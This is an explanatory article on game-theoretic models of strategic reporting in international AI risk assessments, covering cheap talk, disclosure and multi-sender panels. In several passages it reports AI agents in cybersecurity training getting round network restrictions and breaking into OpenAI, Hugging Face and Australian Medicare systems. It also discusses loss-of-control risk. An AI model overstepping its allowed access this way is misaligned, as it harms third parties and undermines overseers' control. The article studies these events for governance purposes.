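# Strategic information transmission in shared international AI risk assessments

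## Who reports on AI risk, to whom, and why they might shade the truth

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that studies communication between parties who want different things. One party knows something that another must act on, and they would choose different actions. The informed party may tell the truth, exaggerate, stay vague or say nothing. The other party knows this and has to decide how much to believe. Economists developed these models mostly to study firms and regulators, and political scientists have used similar ones for states trying to guess whether a rival will fight.

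International assessments of AI fit the same description. A shared assessment is a finding on AI capability or risk that several governments intend to rely on together. Its reporters (game theorists call them "senders") are the countries, companies and experts who send messages about what they know. Its reader (the "receiver") is whoever acts on those messages, either an assessment panel or the governments it serves. The reporters gain or lose depending on what the reader concludes. Little published work applies the models directly to AI assessments, so most of their implications for AI are theoretical, and only some are supported by evidence from actual reports.

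### The assessments of 2026

The older series goes back to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a common evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and reviews evidence published before December 2025 on risks at the frontier of the technology. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The writers control the text and make no policy recommendations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are among the industry reviewers who comment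 on it.

The UN General Assembly set up the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members and covers benefits as well as risks, but its mandate excludes military AI. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The Panel said in a release, reported by Xinhua (2026), that governments were making decisions amid "often conflicting sources of evidence". Its next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027.

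In between, the Panel can issue shorter briefs. The first, issued on 21 September 2026, covered one incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), treats the incident as a warning of how people could lose control of capable agents, but gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

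The two assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel's preliminary report also cites the International AI Safety Report when it describes how little governments can see of company testing. Agreement between the two is some evidence, but weaker than if two separate investigations had reached the same result.

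### Who holds the evidence

Both bodies mostly synthesise other people's research, so the quality of their findings depends on what others disclose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary report that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluations. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of those models, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13.

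According to Bengio and colleagues, the firms keep to themselves what data they trained on, what safety problems came up in development, and how models did on internal tests. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. But outsiders can't easily fill the gap by repeating the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any they sell, and these are the hardest for outsiders to examine. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in was a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company. The Panel's brief on the incident had to draw on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by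 the evaluation group METR, and wider research.

Governments hold some evidence of their own, which doesn't automatically reach a shared assessment. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI, but it is not releasing the framework publicly (*AISN #79*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act provides for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). So a government can receive reports from companies and then report to other governments, with its own reasons to pass on only part of what it learned.

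### Motives, by direction

A developer with bad news to report has an obvious motive to understate the risk, because a high finding could cross a halt threshold, the level of assessed capability or risk at which development should stop. Leading developers have already held back models that exceeded risk limits, but the Panel's preliminary report points out that they set those limits themselves and that nobody outside verifies them. Bad news also brings investigations. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the inquiries that the Hugging Face incident had prompted by early November: those of a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and four attorneys general acting individually.

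Actors can shade the truth without lying. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without legal protection for those who come forward, actors may have strong reasons to suppress risk information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises the possibility that a duty to publish findings could discourage developers from looking closely at their own practices. Commitments to share information can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on sharing information with governments and other companies because its commitment relied on phrases like "may" and "aim to".

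The timing and wording of reports matter too. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, accuses the company of concealing an incident, although a delay of some weeks could also mean it was still working out what had happened. OpenAI says it first understood the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a security issue and later as a case of misalignment, meaning that its models pursued a task by means their developers didn't intend. The later description sounds franker, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that talk of "misaligned" or "rogue" agents draws attention away from the design environment and management's decisions. All of these descriptions could be sincere, but they lead investigators to focus on different people.

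A developer may also overstate capability to impress investors, customers or recruits. The incentive is easy to see, though there is no good published evidence on how often it distorts risk reporting. It complicates the incentive to understate capability to regulators, because a company can't comfortably tell investors that its model is powerful and regulators that it is weak if both read the same document. It can, however, tell both that the model is powerful and under control. If that's right, developers should shade the truth more in claims about safeguards, which are also harder for outsiders to test, than in claims about capability.

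Countries also have motives to shade the truth in both directions, though the argument for this is almost entirely reasoning from incentives. A leading country may hide its lead to avoid provoking rivals into speeding up, or to avoid calls for a halt, from which it would lose most. Or it may advertise the lead to deter rivals or attract allies. A lagging country gains from a halt that binds the leader, so it may exaggerate how dangerous the leader's systems are. It also has less evidence, so its honest overestimates are hard to tell from strategic ones. Intentions are at issue between states as well as capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state with private information about whether it would violate another state's sovereignty once powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage.

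### A worked example

An example with invented numbers introduces the basic vocabulary. A developer has tested a new system and knows its true risk, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose θ can only be 0.4 ("low") or 0.8 ("high"). The reader doesn't know which it is, but thinks one in four systems of this kind is high. That starting estimate is the *prior*. With only the prior to go on, the reader expects a risk of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The reader sets the strictness of the safeguards, also from 0 to 1, equal to the risk it expects.

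Now the developer reports "low". How far should the reader move? Imagine 120 such developers, 30 with high-risk systems and 90 with low-risk ones. All 90 say "low", and so do 10 of the 30 who ought to say "high". The reader hears "low" 100 times, and 10 of those reports are false. The *updated belief* that the system is high-risk is therefore 10%, down from 25%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

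$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{"low"}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4} + 1\times\tfrac{3}{4}} = 0.1$$

Expected risk falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. The size of the drop depends on how often high-risk developers also report low risk. If they always admitted their risk, the same report would lower expected risk to 0.4, and if they never did, the reader would learn nothing and expected risk would stay at 0.5.

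The share of high-risk developers who lie should follow from what they want, though, rather than be assumed. *Bias*, written b, is the response the reporter wants minus the response the reader would choose if fully informed. A developer that wants lighter safeguards than the reader does has a negative b, while a lagging country reporting on its rival would have a positive one. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies.

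If b = −0.1, a developer wants safeguards 0.1 lower than the reader would choose. Suppose the reader believes what the developer reports. A developer with a high-risk system wants safeguards at 0.7. If it reports "high", it gets 0.8, which is off by 0.1. If it reports "low", it gets 0.4, which is off by 0.3, so it tells the truth. A developer with a low-risk system wants 0.3, so it also gets closer to what it wants by truthfully reporting "low". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium despite the conflict of interest.

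With b = −0.3, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. The high-risk developer now wants safeguards at 0.5, so it would rather report "low" and get 0.4 than tell the truth and get 0.8. The reader can work this out and stops believing "low". The only equilibrium left is *babbling*, in which messages carry no information and the reader ignores them, setting safeguards at 0.5.

The high-risk developer gets exactly the 0.5 it wanted. The low-risk developer also gets 0.5, but it would have had 0.4 if the reader had believed it. It loses because it has no way to distinguish itself from a high-risk developer.

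### Three questions that select a model

What the low-risk developer can do about this depends on the kind of message available to it.

If the developer can offer only its word, its message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it carries no direct penalty, it binds nobody and nobody can verify it. If the developer instead holds test records that it can withhold but not forge, it can make a verifiable disclosure. The low-risk developer shows its records and gets 0.4, and the reader then has reason to suspect any developer that shows nothing. Theorists use the term unraveling for this process, in which readers treat silence as bad news until almost every developer discloses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) credits the argument to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. Whether a claim can be verified also depends on the reader. American officials with early access to a model may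 be able to test a claim that a UN scientist has to take on trust.

In Bayesian persuasion, the reporter chooses a test before anyone knows the result and binds itself to publish whatever comes out, so it influences its audience through the choice of test. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) uses a game to show what can happen without that commitment. An AI system observes whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. If the defender is strong, the AI has reason to prove it, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker can therefore infer from silence that the defender is weak, and the defender can end up worse off, on average, than if the AI had known nothing. The AI could fix this with a binding promise to stay silent in every case, but not with a promise it can drop once it has seen the facts.

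A costly signal is an act that the reader believes because a party of another type, such as a careless developer posing as a careful one, would lose too much by taking it. A three-month delay that hurts careful and careless developers equally doesn't help the reader tell them apart. If outside inspectors use those months to examine the system, the careless developer has more to lose, so agreeing to the delay is some evidence of care. *Demonstrating Restraint* applies the idea to states and compares several kinds of costly signal, including spending money up front and limiting one's own later choices.

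These questions apply better to individual statements than to whole documents. A company's safety report may contain a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce on the released model, a threshold that the company announced before testing, and a paragraph about its careful internal culture. Only the paragraph about culture is cheap talk. But if the company keeps the model internal, outsiders can't reproduce the score, and unless someone gets inside access, readers have to judge how far to trust the developer's word.

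## What one reporter's unchecked word can convey

In the example with two risk levels, a developer with a bias of 0.1 told the truth because the only lie available was too big to benefit it. This works only because there are two levels. If the true level can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the developer can choose a lie small enough to benefit it, so it no longer reports the exact level, however small its bias is.

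*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that an unchecked report can still convey some information, but only in broad categories, which get broader as the two sides' preferences diverge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), by Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, sets out the simplest version, in which an adviser wants a stronger response than the reader would choose. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a developer who wants lighter safeguards.

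The developer knows θ, and the reader knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The developer sends a cheap-talk message. The reader then chooses a response a, and each side loses the square of the distance between a and what it wanted:

$$\text{reader's loss} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{developer's loss} = \big(a-(\theta-b)\big)^2$$

This developer's bias is negative as defined earlier, but here b stands for its size, which keeps minus signs out of the algebra. With squared losses, the reader's best response to any message is the average true level among the developers who would send it.

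### Why exact reports fail

Suppose the bias b is 0.12 and the reader believes every report. A developer with a true level of 0.6 wants a response of 0.48, so it reports 0.48. A reader who knows the bias will add 0.12 back, but then the developer does better by reporting 0.36, and the reader has to add 0.24. This continues until the reports reach the bottom of the scale and no longer distinguish one system from another.

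A cleverer code doesn't help. If the reader could work out the exact level from the message, each developer would send the message that belongs to a slightly safer system to get a response closer to the one it wants.

### Why vague reports survive

Vagueness helps because it rules out small lies. Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", and both sides understand "low" to mean a true level below some threshold. A developer that wants to shade its report a little can only switch to the other category, which may move the response further than it would like.

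For this to be an equilibrium, a developer exactly at the split must be indifferent between the two words. The response to each word is the midpoint of its interval. If the lower interval has length ℓ₁, its midpoint is ℓ₁/2 below the split, and the developer's preferred response is b below the split, so "low" misses by ℓ₁/2 − b. If the upper interval has length ℓ₂, "high" misses by ℓ₂/2 + b. Setting the two equal gives

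$$\frac{\ell_1}{2}-b=\frac{\ell_2}{2}+b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ell_2=\ell_1-4b$$

With more than two categories, the same condition holds at every boundary, so each interval is 4b shorter than the one below it.

This also limits the number of intervals. If the top interval has length ℓ, the next has length ℓ + 4b, the one after that ℓ + 8b, and N of them add up to Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b. The total must be 1 and ℓ must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The most informative equilibrium has the largest N that satisfies this condition.

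With b = 0.12, two intervals are possible (2 × 2 × 1 × 0.12 = 0.48, which is below 1) but three are not (1.44). Their lengths are 0.74 and 0.26, so the split is at 0.74, and the responses to "low" and "high" are 0.37 and 0.87. A developer at 0.8 wants a response of 0.68. It reports "high" because 0.87 misses by 0.19, while 0.37 misses by 0.31. A developer at 0.7 wants 0.58, which is closer to 0.37, so it reports "low".

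To see how much the reader learns, note that squared error inside an interval of length ℓ averages ℓ²/12, and that the true level falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Summing ℓ³/12 over the N intervals gives

$$\text{average error}=\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

The first term is the error that N equal intervals would leave, and the second is the error added because the intervals are unequal. For b = 0.12, the total error is 0.035, against 0.083 without a report.

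| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49, 0.82, 0.99 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65, 0.99 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.25, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the developer's reports convey no information. Even a developer at the top of the scale wants a response of only 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 the reader would choose with no information and the 1.0 the reader would choose after a full confession. No developer therefore strictly prefers to confess.

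The developer loses from this too. Its average loss is the reader's error plus b², which for b = 0.12 comes to about 0.050 with two intervals and 0.098 with babbling. If it could commit to reporting exactly, it would lose only 0.014. On average it would like readers to believe it, but once it knows its own result it would rather shade the number, and words alone can't commit it to reporting exactly.

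The exact figures depend on the assumption that all risk levels are equally likely. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that a biased reporter who can offer only its word can convey only a limited number of categories, even when some levels are more likely than others. If the developer has only an estimate of the true level, the same reasoning applies to the estimate, and the developer's own uncertainty adds to the reader's error.

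### Admissions against interest

The intervals shrink towards the top of the scale, so an admission of high risk is more precise than a reassurance. With b = 0.12, "high" places the true level within a band 0.26 wide, and "low" within a band 0.74 wide. The average squared error is about 0.006 after "high" and roughly eight times as large, 0.046, after "low". A reader that hears "low" should lower its response from 0.5 to 0.37, though the true level could still be as high as 0.74.

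Both words are true in equilibrium, so this isn't because developers who confess are more honest. It's because most developers would say "low", including some whose systems are fairly dangerous. The reverse holds for a reporter with the opposite bias, such as a lagging country describing its rival's systems. The split is then at 0.26, and the more precise message is that the rival's system is safe.

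One OpenAI statement contains both an admission and a reassurance. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to the company, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June, and that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. If both claims were pure cheap talk, the reader should give the admission more weight. But the break-in happened on someone else's computers, and the company may have expected the Australian government to find out. If so, the admission is weaker evidence of the company's candour.

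Vague wording is weak evidence of bias, since an honest but uncertain developer would also use a few broad levels. Stronger evidence would be one broad low-risk level that covers most systems, with narrow levels at the dangerous end. But an honest developer might also use such levels if most systems really are low-risk.

### When the only response is to halt

So far the reader could fine-tune its response. Suppose instead that the reader can only halt development or let it continue, and that it halts whenever the risk it expects reaches its threshold. The developer would itself favour a halt if the true risk were above 0.8.

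The developer says whether its system is above or below 0.8. The reader then expects 0.9 if the developer says "above" and 0.4 if it says "below". These numbers, like the thresholds that follow, are illustrative.

A reader with a halt threshold of 0.45 will follow the report, halting when it implies an expected level of 0.9 and letting development continue when it implies 0.4. With no report, the reader would expect 0.5 and halt everything, so the report allows the four in five systems below 0.8 to continue. Some of these lie between 0.45 and 0.8, and the reader would have halted them had it known which they were. If each halt is scored as the true level minus 0.45, halting everything is worth 0.05 on average, following the report is worth 0.09, and full information would be worth about 0.15.

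A more cautious reader might have a halt threshold of 0.35. When the developer says "below 0.8", this reader still expects 0.4, which is over its threshold, so it halts. It halts whatever the developer reports, so the report is worthless. Allowing a wider range of messages wouldn't help, because if any message persuaded this reader not to halt, every developer below 0.8 would send it, and the reader would again expect 0.4.

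The cautious reader is right by its own standard to halt everything, which is worth 0.15, while following the report is worth only 0.11. But it then makes no use of the developer's knowledge. This developer's report matters only to readers whose thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.9. A stricter halt threshold can therefore leave governments knowing less, which is an argument against setting it very low. The effect depends, however, on the level at which governments would actually stop development, which may be higher than the one they publish. If a government announces 0.35 but would never halt every project, developers will work out its real threshold and report accordingly.

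A developer that never wants a halt will send whichever message keeps development going, whatever the truth, so the reader learns nothing. The reader also learns nothing from a rival that always wants the leader to halt. Cheap talk can inform the reader only if what the reporter wants depends on what it knows. This is one reason to prefer graded responses to a single yes-or-no decision. A developer that would never accept a halt might still accept heavier safeguards on a more dangerous system, in which case its reports could be informative.

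### The same interests can support good or bad communication

Even when informative reporting is possible, the model doesn't guarantee it, because babbling is always an equilibrium too. A developer whose reports will be ignored has no reason to make them informative, and the reader is right to ignore uninformative reports.

There may be several more equilibria in between. With b = 0.04 there are equilibria with one, two, three and four intervals, and their average errors are 0.083, 0.022, 0.014 and 0.013. Both sides prefer four intervals before the developer learns its own result, which is a reason to expect them to settle there. Economists have also proposed formal criteria for choosing among the equilibria, but two parties with a history of mistrust could be stuck at one interval even though their interests would support four. The words also have no fixed meaning, so "serious" is informative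 only if both sides have come to use it for the same range of cases.

### What happens in experiments

People tell the truth more than the theory predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) tested the Crawford–Sobel model in the laboratory. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarise the results, senders conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but they conveyed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows. Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa (2009) examined one possible explanation, that people reason only a few steps ahead. A sender who starts from the truth and distorts it only once still reveals much of what they know.

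It's unclear how far this carries over to reports on AI risk. An aversion to lying might persist inside a company, but shallow reasoning is less likely to, because lawyers and communications staff have time to consider how regulators will read each phrase.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the reporter's position. Each model was given a true level between 0 and 1, a bias and the payoff rule, and then sent one message to a simulated reader. The upward bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The prompt either described the payoffs neutrally, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. The planned run covered four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) with 200 true levels for each combination of model, bias and prompt, or 12,000 calls. The researchers then added two more kinds of prompt and four models that reason before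 answering, which brought the total to 39,569 calls. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its replies broke the required format.

They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The models revealed much more than the theory predicts:

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
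| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models gave precise reports, typically the true level plus their bias. When the bias b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models reported almost the same way whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or to be honest.

When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other models almost never did. As a control, the researchers also gave a number of intervals too large to be possible. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes stated the true intervals anyway, in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 mostly used the wrong number, so its earlier success may have come from filling in a pattern.

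The study's design gave the models a reason to be open. The simulated reader had learned how each model exaggerated by comparing past messages with the true levels, and it subtracted the exaggeration. Vagueness only hurts a sender facing such a reader, and in 29 of 32 comparisons, telling a model the number of intervals increased its own losses. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

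Governments reading AI risk reports are in a worse position than that simulated reader because they seldom learn the true level afterwards, so they can't easily estimate how much each company distorts its numbers. Even so, a reporter who exaggerates but gives exact numbers is more useful than an equilibrium reporter who strategically reports in categories. A naive reader who takes "true level plus 0.12" at face value has an average squared error of 0.014, less than half of the 0.035 it would have with an equilibrium reporter with the same bias.

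### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel whose messages will be mostly cheap talk. The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that it has two parts, a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments had already held a first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade talks.

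The United States and China have an obvious shared interest in avoiding an accidental conflict. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the two countries' AI talks, retells a CNN report about a near miss in the spring. An American military analyst used a chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

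Chinese specialists worry about similar mistakes. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A Chinese expert summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and recommends narrow areas where interests overlap, such as communication about incidents. The agreement avoids the main disputes. Huxiu notes that the US trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda, and that China went ahead with the talks although American agencies had just accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. In the model's terms, the two governments have picked a subject on which their bias is small. Their bias would probably be above 0.25 on questions about who is ahead.

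A small bias doesn't make every message believable, however. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's power grid, and the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate. (All the numbers here are invented.) The first country calls to say it was an accident. It would say so even if the attack were deliberate, to avoid retaliation, so the victim should still put the chance at 30%. On this one question, the caller is like the developer who never wants a halt. A hotline might not have helped with the cargo ship either, because China would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

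A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is different: "One of our agents has escaped. Disconnect these systems." A country that has lost control of an agent wants the other side to act on this, and a country that is attacking doesn't. The warning is still only words, but the two kinds of sender want different responses, so the victim can believe it. (A government might send a false alarm to make its rival disconnect something useful, which is the bias that would limit this kind of message.)

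If such warnings become normal, silence becomes more alarming. Suppose a country that has had an accident warns in time in 80% of cases and an attacker never warns. A victim that discovers a break-in without a warning should then raise its estimate of a deliberate attack from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. This is a serious drawback, because a government can warn only of what it knows about, and OpenAI was slow to recognise even its own models' break-in at Hugging Face as misalignment.

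If countries warn of only 40% of accidents, perhaps because they don't think the rest count as reportable, the estimate after silence is 42%. Silence is then less damning, but the channel is also less useful. The US–China channel is in roughly this position, because nobody has said publicly what counts as reportable. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes adds that public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The two governments don't even use the same name for the subject, which is "super intelligence" in the official American text and AI in the Chinese one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

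Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. According to Huxiu, the United States and China disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone. Each side could benefit from a definition that covers the other's accidents but not its own.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account on what the November dialogue should cover, suggests a joint classification of AI risks by severity and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and how to deal with a failure to report. The classification would give both sides a common vocabulary, but a long scale would be of little use if the bias is large. With a bias of 0.12, a scale with ten grades can't carry more information than one with two. Rules with consequences would have more effect, because a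 reporter would then be penalized for staying silent.

The November meetings don't seem to have settled any of this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's later statement that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use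 AI. It describes no way for either side to check this, and a government could make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it.

It is also unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place in November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no date for it. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still carried a note that the talks were due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

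## Comparing the reports of several countries and companies

A panel can seldom check a report itself, but it can often ask someone else, since a system's developer, the government that regulates it and a foreign rival may all have something to report. Whether a second report helps depends on what the second reporter wants and whether it knows the same things as the first. The numbers in the examples are illustrative.

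### Two reporters on one question

Suppose two developers both know how dangerous a common type of system is, and both want safeguards 0.12 lighter than the panel would choose. They report at the same time, and the panel believes whichever report is higher. Truthful reporting by both is an equilibrium, because if one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by reporting a lower number, which the panel ignores, and loses by reporting a higher one.

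Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, gives two reasons to distrust this kind of result. First, developers who talk beforehand can agree to understate the risk by 0.12 each, which gets them exactly the safeguards they want, so neither has a reason to back out. Second, the rule fails if developers sometimes make mistakes. A panel that hears 0.6 and 0.36 can't tell which report is wrong, so its best estimate is about halfway, at 0.48. If the true level is 0.6 and the other developer reports it accurately, a developer that knows this can get the 0.48 it wants by reporting 0.36.

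Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), study two experts who speak in turn about a single quantity. No equilibrium reveals its exact value. If the experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one, because the second expert has no reason to correct a distortion that benefits them both. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps.

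Opposed biases can help because the panel can learn from one party when risk is high and from the other when it is low. Suppose the panel asks the developer only whether the risk level is above 0.83, and asks a rival country, which wants safeguards 0.12 heavier than the panel does, only whether it is below 0.17. The panel sets safeguards at 0.91 if the developer says yes, 0.09 if the rival says yes, and 0.5 if neither does. When the level is 0.83, the developer wants 0.71, midway between 0.5 and 0.91, so it says yes above that level and no below it. The same reasoning applies to the rival at 0.17. The average squared error is 0.024, compared with 0.035 when the panel hears from the developer alone.

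If these two report simultaneously, the panel could in theory learn the exact level from them. Battaglini's result implies that an equilibrium with exact reports exists as long as the two biases add up to no more than half the scale, and here they add up to 0.24. But the panel has to react very strangely to disagreement. If the developer reports 0.5 and the rival 0.6, the panel must respond with 0.36 or less, or with 0.74 or more, to discourage both from lying, although both reports fall between those values. Battaglini calls such equilibria a theoretical possibility, and they fail when reporters can make mistakes.

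A round of rebuttal is more promising. Krishna and Morgan find that an extended debate, in which the first expert can answer the second, may reveal the exact level. But *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that when the experts' biases are opposed and large enough, and the scale has a minimum and maximum, no number of rounds will fully reveal the level.

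All these results assume that both experts know the true level. A rival country has the right motive to contradict a developer but often lacks the evidence to do so. The finding that a like-minded expert adds nothing also depends on this assumption, so a second developer with the same bias may still be worth asking if it has run tests that the first has not.

### Cyber risk and biological risk

The result changes considerably when a panel has more than one finding to make, as it usually does. Battaglini (2002) shows that two experts can then typically reveal everything, however much their interests conflict with the reader's.

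Suppose a panel must assess how much a class of AI systems helps with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. Countries A and B both know the true level of each. A's firms sell cyber tools, so A wants the response to cyber risk to be 0.2 lighter than the panel would choose, but it has no stake in the biological finding. B has a large biotechnology industry, so it wants the response to biological risk to be 0.2 lighter, but it has no stake in the cyber finding.

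The panel believes A about biology and B about cyber, and ignores everything else they report. If the true levels are 0.7 for cyber and 0.3 for biology, B's report sets the cyber response at 0.7, so A can affect only the biological response. A wants that response to be right, so it reports 0.3. B likewise can affect only the cyber response, which it wants to be right, so it reports 0.7. A has no reason to lie about biology, however much lighter it wants the cyber response to be.

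The trick also works when the countries' stakes overlap. Suppose A wants the cyber response 0.2 lighter and the biological response 0.1 lighter, while B still cares only about biology. The panel now asks A for the biological level and B for twice the cyber level plus the biological level. Honest answers are 0.3 and 1.7, so the panel works out that cyber risk is 0.7. If A reports 0.2 for biology, the panel concludes that the cyber level is (1.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.75. A gets the biological response it wanted but a worse cyber response, and its total loss rises from 0.050 to 0.063. In general, the panel uses B's answer so that A can only trade one finding against the other at a rate that leaves A worse off. This is possible unless the two countries' biases lie along the same line, as when both want the two responses lighter in the same proportion.

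A panel that follows Battaglini's result has to ask each country about the subject on which it has nothing to gain, because reporters won't choose that subject themselves. Battaglini cites an account of the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act in which each side presented evidence on the issue that helped its case. Supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, and opponents talked about jobs.

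### Where the two-country result weakens

The panel needs to know the direction of each country's stake, but not its size. Suppose A also has a small stake in biology and wants that response to be 0.04 lighter. A is then an ordinary biased reporter on biology, and by the interval result its report can distinguish at most four levels. The average squared error on biology rises from zero to 0.013, still far below the 0.083 the panel would have with no report.

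If the panel knew about this stake, it could ask a different pair of questions and recover the exact levels. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study a reader who is unsure of the directions of the senders' biases and has a limited range of responses. Battaglini's construction no longer works in this case, and exact reporting is possible only if it would be possible for every pair of directions the reader thinks the biases might have. So the wider the range of motives a panel must allow for, the less it can expect to learn this way.

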